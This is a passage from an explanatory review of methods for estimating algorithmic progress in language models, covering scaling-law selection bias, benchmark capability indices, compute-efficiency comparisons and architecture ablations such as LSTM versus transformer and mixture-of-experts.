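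Ho and colleagues doubted this explanation because adding an irreducible loss to the formula hardly changed the exponents. But the fitted irreducible loss for WikiText-103 was almost zero, so they were comparing two nearly identical formulas. The test doesn't show what the exponents would be if the true irreducible loss were large.

Whitfill's equations also imply that selection can't explain the whole gap. Selection changes how much of the improvement is attributed to data and how much to time, but it doesn't change how fast the loss falls when both follow their usual trends. With an exponent of 0.37, dataset growth of about 12 percent a year would explain the entire fall in the data term. Any faster growth would mean that software had become worse. Ho and colleagues' sample ranges from models trained only on a benchmark's own text to Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, so datasets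 almost certainly grew faster than that.

Even a much smaller bias would change the original estimate. If datasets grew 2.5-fold a year, the average that Bengio and colleagues report, raising the exponent from 0.04 to 0.06 would cut the growth rate from 0.90 to about 0.29 a year. The ninefold correction is poorly supported, but a threefold one would need only a modest amount of selection. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho concedes that the assumption of equal software is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because other methods suggest the same. But most of those methods also rely on published models, so they may share the bias.

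### Possible remedies

The cleanest solution is an experiment in which researchers assign the compute or the methods themselves, so that neither depends on the other. Whitfill also suggests looking for what economists call an instrument, which here means something that changes developers' compute budgets without affecting the quality of their methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify if the delay had nothing to do with the developer's research. Researchers would need many such events to estimate a scaling exponent, and developers seldom publish details about them.

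Another approach lets software quality vary in the formula. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates a shared trend and separate effects for each developer and each model. It finds that training compute for the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from shared progress and company-specific methods. Developer effects remove the bias from lasting differences between companies, but not the bias that arises when a company discovers a better method and then changes the size of its next model in response.

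Researchers can also estimate the effect of compute by comparing models within a family, meaning models that share a developer and a method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with benchmark scores, but its main analysis has only three suitable families, with about five models in each. Including every model with a compute estimate provides far more data but mixes the effect of better software into the estimated effect of compute. According to the paper, this probably overstates the effect of compute and understates the rate of software progress.

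## Comparing benchmark scores of released models

Most recent studies use benchmark scores instead of loss. Anyone with access to a model can test it, even if its developer discloses nothing about the training, and the score reflects post-training as well as pretraining. But each benchmark can only distinguish models within a narrow range of ability. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Researchers therefore have to combine benchmarks to track progress over several years.

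### One scale from many tests

A team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed a way to do this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

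The fit estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared on one scale without being tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models connect their benchmarks. If an old model was tested only on benchmark A and a new one only on benchmark B, the fit can use scores from models tested on both to estimate how much harder B is.

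The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI currently sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while the original study used a different scale on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The calculation uses no dates or compute figures, so researchers can examine how the scores relate to each without assuming the relationship in advance.

### Four answers from one dataset

To estimate software progress, the team assumed that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

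C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). In the main analysis, k averaged 0.168 across three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly reduction in compute of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

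That result depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate k. Llama 2 gives 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4×. Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a gain of 20×, because a lower k attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to software. The team found no good explanation for the low Llama 3.1 value, but also no good reason to exclude it. If total capability rose by 0.55 units a year, software accounts for roughly half of that rise with the Llama 2 value and nearly three quarters with the Llama 3.1 value.

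The team also tried other methods:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the three Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from all models with a compute estimate, ignoring dates | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| One regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 10× | 2× to 400× |

Later models tend to use more compute, which explains much of the gap between the two middle rows. The regression on both compute and release date may also suffer from the selection bias that Whitfill describes. The 20× estimate implies a k of about 0.12, close to the value from Llama 3.1 that the team distrusts.

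The direct comparison doesn't require a value for k. For each of ten narrow bands of capability, the team measured how quickly the minimum compute needed to enter the band fell. The yearly rates were 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400. The median is 10, but the bands overlap, so these aren't ten independent measurements. The two largest rates come from neighboring bands that share most of their range.

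### How a single pair can mislead

Comparing models from different companies can confuse differences between the companies with software progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the compute. Repeating that fivefold reduction every month for a year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, which is an implausible rate of software progress. The two companies had different methods, and xAI may simply have used compute less efficiently. If GPT-5 had come out a month before Grok 4, the same calculation would have shown software getting worse at the same rate.

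The fivefold difference is uncertain, because the ratio of two fairly good compute estimates can be wrong by a factor of almost five. Annualizing a difference between models released a month apart raises any such error to the twelfth power, whereas over five years a fivefold error would change the yearly rate by a factor of only about 1.4.

Pairs released far apart are therefore safer. Epoch AI compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU. To convert the difference into a rate, Epoch AI estimated how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. This gave a software gain of 2× to 5× a year, or roughly 30× to 3,000× over five years.

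This estimate could be too low because OpenAI improved its methods from one GPT model to the next, so the curve overstates the gains from compute alone. It could also be too high because gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before answering, which uses compute that the comparison leaves out. The model may also have learned from a larger model's outputs.

Distillation of this kind can make a small model look very efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of a larger model called BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't exist. A developer who already has the larger model does save compute, but the result doesn't show that anyone could have reached the same performance from scratch with 3 percent of the compute.

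### Catching up and moving ahead

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Aaron Scher distinguishes two quantities that people often call algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is how much software would improve the best models if compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the models being compared already exist.

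Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because once a model reaches a new level, other developers can train on its outputs, copy any methods that become public and commit money to a goal they know is achievable. On the other hand, better algorithms could matter especially at the frontier if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there. Scher isn't sure how sharply returns diminish on practical tasks.

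He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The data run from March 2023 to September 2025.

The median rate across thresholds is 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights he chose by judgment, gives 57×, which he rounds to 60×. The 45-point threshold raises this average a lot. The rate there is about 30,000× a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that threshold, his weights would give about 25×. The median is the better summary because it hardly depends on such extremes.

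A critic in the comments suspected that two models known for heavy use of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high rates. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the objection but still thought the method unreliable because the results varied so widely.

Errors in the compute figures are a more persistent problem. Because the method selects the model with the least compute, it tends to pick models whose compute figures are underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave rates such as 200×, until Scher found that a couple of database entries were wrong.

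He also checked the trend against two models from the same developer, Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to a reduction in training compute of roughly 40× a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning, and running it on the tests cost more even though it is much smaller, which offset some of the saving in training.

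Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rose from 6× to 9× when the analysis followed the most efficient models at each date rather than the most capable ones. This fits Scher's distinction, but with uncertainties this large the difference is only suggestive.

### Compute at the top, technique below it

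For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, at MIT, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures the shared trend. Dividing either this term or the developer term by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The period term rose by 0.69, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

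They then used the formula to explain two changes. One is the improvement in the best model. The other is the shrinking of the smallest model that scores at least 15 percent, after a correction for guessing. These are the contributions in log-odds:

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
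| Compute | up about 5,000× | down about 50× |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

For the top models, compute contributes more than the whole gain. The often-quoted 80 to 90 percent is a related figure, the share of a top model's performance that the formula attributes to compute (77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5). Shared progress contributed 0.7 in both columns, but in the second column, compute falls while the score barely changes, so technique makes up the difference. The two results differ largely because of how the researchers chose the models, and they don't conflict.

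The compute figures behind these results are uncertain. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Another commenter on Scher's post puts it at about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth as much. With that lower figure, compute would still be the largest factor, contributing 1.9 of the gain of 2.5, or about three quarters. Most of the odd −1.3 in the remainder would disappear.

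Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the best model. They put its compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives for all 671 billion parameters. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, not about 80 times. If the rest of the formula stayed the same, compute's share of the gain would fall from about four fifths to about a quarter.

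The second column has a similar problem. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The compute figure covers only the second step. Training the larger model took more compute than training Flan-UL2, so the 50-fold reduction in compute was available only to a company that had already trained the larger model.

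### Differences between models are not progress over time

Mertens and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the variation in scores among all 809 models. Compute explains 32 percent of it, developers 14 percent and shared progress about 7 percent, while the remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models. The 7 percent does not measure the contribution of better software to progress.

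The sample of 809 models covers only two and a half years, while compute varies more than 1,300-fold between its 5th and 95th percentiles. In such a sample, compute would explain more of the variation in scores than time, even if the two had contributed equally to the field's advance. If all the models had been released in a single month, release date would explain none of the differences between them, even if software were improving tenfold a year, because every model would have benefited equally.

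The period term also misses progress when one company finds a better method and keeps it secret, because the formula assigns the benefit to that company or to the individual model. The most efficient developers get about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers do, and even within a company, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

The shared gain of 7.5× is about 3.5× a year over the roughly 1.6 years between the midpoints of the first and last periods. This rate is also uncertain. The estimated gain had already reached its full size in the middle period, which would mean no shared progress after mid-2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives a total gain of only 2.2×, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no progress.

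### What design choices add to a prediction

Unlike these studies, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes up the software term. It covers 92 open models with public designs, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model's architecture and the mix of web pages, code, books and other sources in its training data. Where developers hadn't published the mix, the researchers estimated it by having the model generate text without a prompt and classifying the results.

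They then trained one program to predict benchmark scores from only the numbers of parameters and tokens, and another that could also use the design features. These are the average errors on four benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Always guessing the median score | Using parameters and tokens | Adding design features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
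| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (word prediction) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Adding design features to a prediction based on parameters and tokens reduced the remaining error on every benchmark tested, by between 3 and 28 percent. These percentages are relative to that error, so they don't mean that design accounts for up to 28 percent of performance. On MMLU, parameters and tokens removed 8.3 points of error and the design features another 0.4. On HumanEval, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2, and the design features may have helped more there because programming ability depends more on how much code the model was trained on.

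This comparison favors scale because scale comes first. Newer models tend to be trained on more tokens and cleaner text, so the token count can also reflect differences in text quality that nobody recorded. The comparison also favors the design features, since the researchers kept only those that reduced the error on this same set of models.

Among the design features, the data mix mattered more than the architecture. After correcting for a tendency to emphasize large results, Liu and colleagues found average gains of about 1.5 to 3.4 points for three popular architectural choices, and almost nothing for the others. But they included only ordinary transformers, not LSTMs or mixture-of-experts models, so their results can't show the effect of the largest changes in architecture.

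### Training for the test

All these methods assume that a higher score means a more capable model, but developers can also raise scores by training on material that resembles the tests or by publishing only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems in its *FAQ*. Running its own tests helps Epoch AI avoid selective reporting, but it doesn't correct for models that developers have prepared for a particular benchmark. If newer models have had more of this preparation, estimates of software progress will be too high.

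Scher's choice of index may add to the effect. The index gives a lot of weight to tasks in which models use software tools, and older models score badly on these because almost nobody trained models to use tools in 2023.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for such preparation by comparing nine recent benchmarks for which at least one large developer had published a score with ten for which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large or larger, so this isn't clear evidence of targeting, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect either. With a k of 0.168, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling compute, and an advantage of that size built up within one year would make a true software gain of 3× look like 6×. The test would also miss any exam-style training that raised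 scores on both groups.

It is hard to tell how much of Microsoft's efficiency comes from skill and how much from targeting benchmarks. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, Microsoft is among the most efficient developers, with about 60 times the efficiency of small developers. Its models include the Phi series, small models trained largely on synthetic text. Liu and colleagues found that Phi models use unusually many question words when they write freely, which suggests that their training data contained many questions and answers. Such data may teach a model something useful, but it also prepares the model for benchmarks made of questions. When Mertens and colleagues switched to a mathematics benchmark, shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11× and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41× to 186×. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

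Epoch AI guesses that the targeting of benchmarks should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks, though nobody has measured how much.

### Prices as evidence

Some researchers track the price of using a model rather than its training compute. Roodman and Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter over the past three years, or around 13× a year, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*. This reflects cheaper chips, more efficient ways of running models, and competition that cuts profit margins, as well as better training. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress*, which Scher quotes, found that prices fell by 5× to 10× a year. After restricting the analysis to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware,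 the study put the decline at about 3× a year. The adjusted figure still describes the cost of running a model rather than training it. A developer who trains a small model on far more text per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend can use more training compute and still charge less for using the model.

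## Experiments that vary architecture and training method

Released models differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell from benchmark scores what any one design choice contributed. If they train their own models, they can change one component while keeping the training text, tokenizer and test the same. Gundlach and colleagues did this to find which innovations could have produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models up to 2023.

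The experiments mainly compare the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, which relates the tokens in a passage directly to one another.

### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started from a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They tried several learning rates for each version, then measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

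| Newer component | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
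| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other schedules | under 1.05× |

Normalization rescales the signals inside a network to keep them from becoming too large or too small. An activation function lets a network compute more than weighted sums.

No change reached a 2× gain. But the test is easy. A model with a loss of 5.3 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, so a component that helps with subtler patterns could look nearly useless. The training passages were also only 128 tokens long, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on that length.

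### Why the separate gains overstate the total

Multiplying the gains from each change, including the switch from an LSTM to an early transformer, gives 21.7×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 7.9× when they made all the changes together.

Nearly all of that shortfall comes from changes to the transformer after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. Based on the gain from each change separately, it should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much.

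They explain this with an analogy to cars. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T, because the other parts no longer suit the engine. Similarly, reverting one component loses both its own benefit and the benefit of its fit with the other components. Reverting components one at a time therefore counts the value of that fit more than once.

Both estimates fall short of the predicted 3.55×, but the size of the shortfall is less certain. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7×.

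Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### A lead that grows with compute

Some of the missing gain might appear only in larger models. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

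The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The second figure probably relies on extrapolating the LSTM's curve beyond the training runs. According to the published fit, an LSTM needs nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach 4.4, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule.

The Retro and modern transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. Switching from SGD to AdamW also made little difference to the exponent. Of the changes tested, only the move from LSTMs to transformers clearly became more valuable with scale.

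At the compute typical of 2017, the curves show a 77-fold advantage for the transformer over a standard LSTM. Ho and colleagues had estimated a smaller advantage using a statistical model, but they compared transformers with all other models of the same date.

### Allocation as an algorithmic gain

The other change that becomes more valuable with scale is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Kaplan and colleagues' rule favors parameters, whereas the newer one increases both in equal proportion. The switch counts as an algorithmic gain because it lowers the loss with the same architecture and total compute. It requires more text, so only developers who have that text can benefit.

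Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is correct and that developers had followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule, which for compute C gives

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

They took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the budget of a notable model in 2023. The two ways of spending it are:

| | Kaplan and colleagues' rule | Lowest loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' law |
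|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 373 billion |
| Predicted loss above the irreducible minimum | 0.53 | 0.43 |

With the better division, a developer could reach 0.53 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10²², a gain of about 3.7×. At 10¹⁸ FLOP the gain is only about 1.1×, which helps to explain why nobody noticed the mistake in small experiments.

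Perhaps few developers followed the old rule so literally, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule many of them used. Under the old rule, a model trained with GPT-3's compute would have about 510 billion parameters and be trained on 100 billion tokens. Dividing the compute better between parameters and tokens would reduce the amount needed by a factor of 11. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so by the same law a better division would have reduced its compute by a factor of only about 3.

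### Reconstructing the historical gain

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and multiplied the gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan and colleagues' allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Change to Hoffmann and colleagues' allocation | 3.7× | 16% |
| Later transformer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
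| **Total** | **about 3,360×** | |

The last factor is roughly the 1.33× from the Retro comparison multiplied by the published 2× for mixture-of-experts. The total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations, or errors in the exponents could account for the rest.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, they estimate that algorithmic progress might have yielded a gain of only about 20×, less than the roughly 32× improvement in hardware that Moore's law would have produced in ten years. A developer with little compute would therefore have gained far less from the same inventions than one at the frontier.

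The study's estimate of the total gain has changed between versions. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930× in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, about twice the latest figure. Forethought cites 21,400× from an earlier version covering 2017 to 2025, or 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain depends on scale in every version, so these differences matter less to the argument than their size suggests.

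The reconstruction comes within a factor of 6.5 of 22,000×, but this isn't strong confirmation because the 22,000× figure is an extrapolation based on a very wide range of halving times. The reconstruction shows only that a few inventions combined with growing compute could have produced a gain of that order.

### How far the curves extend

Anson Ho, who led the earlier estimate, finds scale dependence plausible but describes the method in Epoch AI's newsletter as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The 352× and 3.7× factors together imply that an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run, to match a well-allocated early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

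Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25 percent larger or smaller. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they required the changed curve to match the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they kept the curve's coefficient fixed instead. The first range is more informative because the curves behind the second no longer match the measured losses, but it still includes totals far below 3,360× as well as Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000×.

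The statistical error in the exponents is small, at most 0.001. The bigger risk is that better training settings would have changed the LSTM's curve. To reduce this risk, Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and model size. They also tested a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than a one-layer LSTM at every size, and they trained without dropout because dropout raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5 in one test.

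They still took most of the other LSTM settings from a 2017 recipe, and they concede that undiscovered "golden" settings could narrow the gap or change how it grows. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until work found settings that made it nearly as good. The success of one layer at 20 million parameters also doesn't show that it would be the best design for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

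A larger experiment could settle some of this. The final runs took only three days on eight older V100 chips, so a well-funded laboratory could extend the LSTM's curve by several orders of magnitude.

### When tuning looks like scale dependence

Recent work on optimizers shows that tuning can easily change the apparent effect of scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, update the parameters of a layer as a matrix rather than one by one. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4× in models with about 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× in those with 1.2 billion.

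Wen and colleagues also found that tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied AdamW baseline could double its training speed. Much of the twofold advantage that developers reported for new optimizers may therefore have come from comparing a tuned optimizer with a poorly tuned baseline.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a different result with the same kind of optimizer in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large) should change as models grow. With these rules, the advantage over AdamW stayed near 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

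Comparisons of architectures and training methods are very sensitive to small differences in loss. If loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a 40 percent change in compute. A slightly poor learning rate can therefore hide a large gain or make one appear where none exists.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) adds to the doubt that the advantage shrinks. At 1.2 billion parameters, the usual version of Muon was about 10 percent faster than AdamW. A version that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant was 20 to 30 percent faster, and its advantage grew with longer training.

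The transformer's measured lead over the LSTM is much larger than these differences, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of it. But the reconstruction depends on how fast the lead grows with size, and a setting that suits LSTMs slightly less well at each larger size would make the measured lead grow faster than the true one.

### Newer recurrent models and mixture-of-experts

The comparison between transformers and LSTMs also depends on the LSTM's design. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models to compare transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned version of the LSTM. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. Across almost five orders of magnitude of compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss than transformers trained with the same amount.

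The setup may have favored xLSTM, because Beck and colleagues adapted the training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model and used mostly passages of 8,192 tokens. The compute needed for a transformer's attention grows with the square of passage length, while the compute for xLSTM's equivalent step grows in proportion to it. Still, the result suggests that the transformer's growing lead is over old LSTMs and not over recurrent models in general. If nobody had invented the transformer, improved LSTMs might have achieved part of the 352× gain.

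The reconstruction uses a constant 2× gain for mixture-of-experts, which is probably too simple. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the gain over dense transformers rises as compute increases and as each token uses a smaller share of the experts.

Their fit predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 3 percent of its experts. To check this, they trained one with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

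This is good evidence for a gain of about 7× at that scale, although one pair of models can't confirm how the gain grows. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360× to nearly 12,000×. But most of that increase probably came after 2023, when the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends, because better methods for increasing the number of experts are recent.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

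Before Gundlach and colleagues' study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divided innovations into two groups. Compute-independent advances give similar gains at small and large compute scales, while compute-dependent advances help little or even hurt performance at small scales but help a great deal at larger ones.

From earlier papers, they estimated gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, which they classified as compute-dependent, and about 1.7× each for rotary encoding and layer normalization, which they classified as compute-independent. These estimates vary in quality. The 20× for the transformer comes from comparing translation systems that performed about equally well but used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 11× for mixture-of-experts comes from dividing the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B by those for DeepSeek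 V3, which differ in much more than their use of experts.

Sanderson and colleagues then tested several techniques on small GPT-2-style models, using Karpathy's nanoGPT code. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared it with a baseline of the same size:

| Change to the baseline | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
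| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query attention saves memory by having parts of the attention mechanism share some of their calculations. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues classified both as compute-dependent, and both hurt performance less in the larger model. Neither improved on the baseline at either size, so the experiment doesn't show the large gains that the definition of compute-dependent requires.

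The compute-independent group also fits its definition poorly, because the combined gain nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size. This may be a real effect of scale, or it may result from stopping training so early, since fully training the standard nanoGPT model takes about 600,000 steps. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training.

Some of the reported gains also conflict with the reported losses. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 versus 3.542). By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, its gain should therefore be above 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, so the figures for these two techniques deserve little weight.

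The gains from the three helpful techniques nearly multiply. Multiplying their separate gains gives 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger one, close to the measured 3.48× and 1.80×. This differs from Gundlach and colleagues' result, but they removed techniques from a modern model, while Sanderson and colleagues added different techniques to an older one. The shortfall that Gundlach and colleagues found may therefore be specific to certain combinations, and it would be a mistake to apply it generally.

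Josephson (2025) acknowledges in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that his team based its classification partly on earlier papers. If a technique appeared only in the largest models, the team took that as a sign that it was compute-dependent. But developers may adopt a technique in large models for reasons unrelated to training. Multi-query attention, for example, mainly makes the finished model run faster. In the original tests, it made text generation about 12 times as fast.

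### What operation counts miss

FlashAttention is a valuable improvement even though it has almost no compute-equivalent gain. It does essentially the same calculation but speeds up training by moving less data between the chip's slow and fast memory. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, a speedup of up to 1.5×.

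The 352× figure compares operation counts, so it also leaves out an important part of what developers gained by switching from LSTMs to transformers. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, while a standard LSTM has to finish each token before starting the next. Modern chips do many calculations in parallel, so an LSTM would take longer to train even if it needed the same number of operations.

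Experiments that compare only successful runs also don't measure reliability. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD and batches larger than 128. RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules had small measured gains, but they also make training more stable. On a large run, avoiding one failure could matter more than reducing operations by 10 percent.

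Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on LessWrong, tries to list these different kinds of improvement. He has no experience of training language models and presents the list as a quick attempt. It has five categories:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm, which he puts at the transformer plus perhaps another 10× since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
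- Techniques that make long passages practical. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
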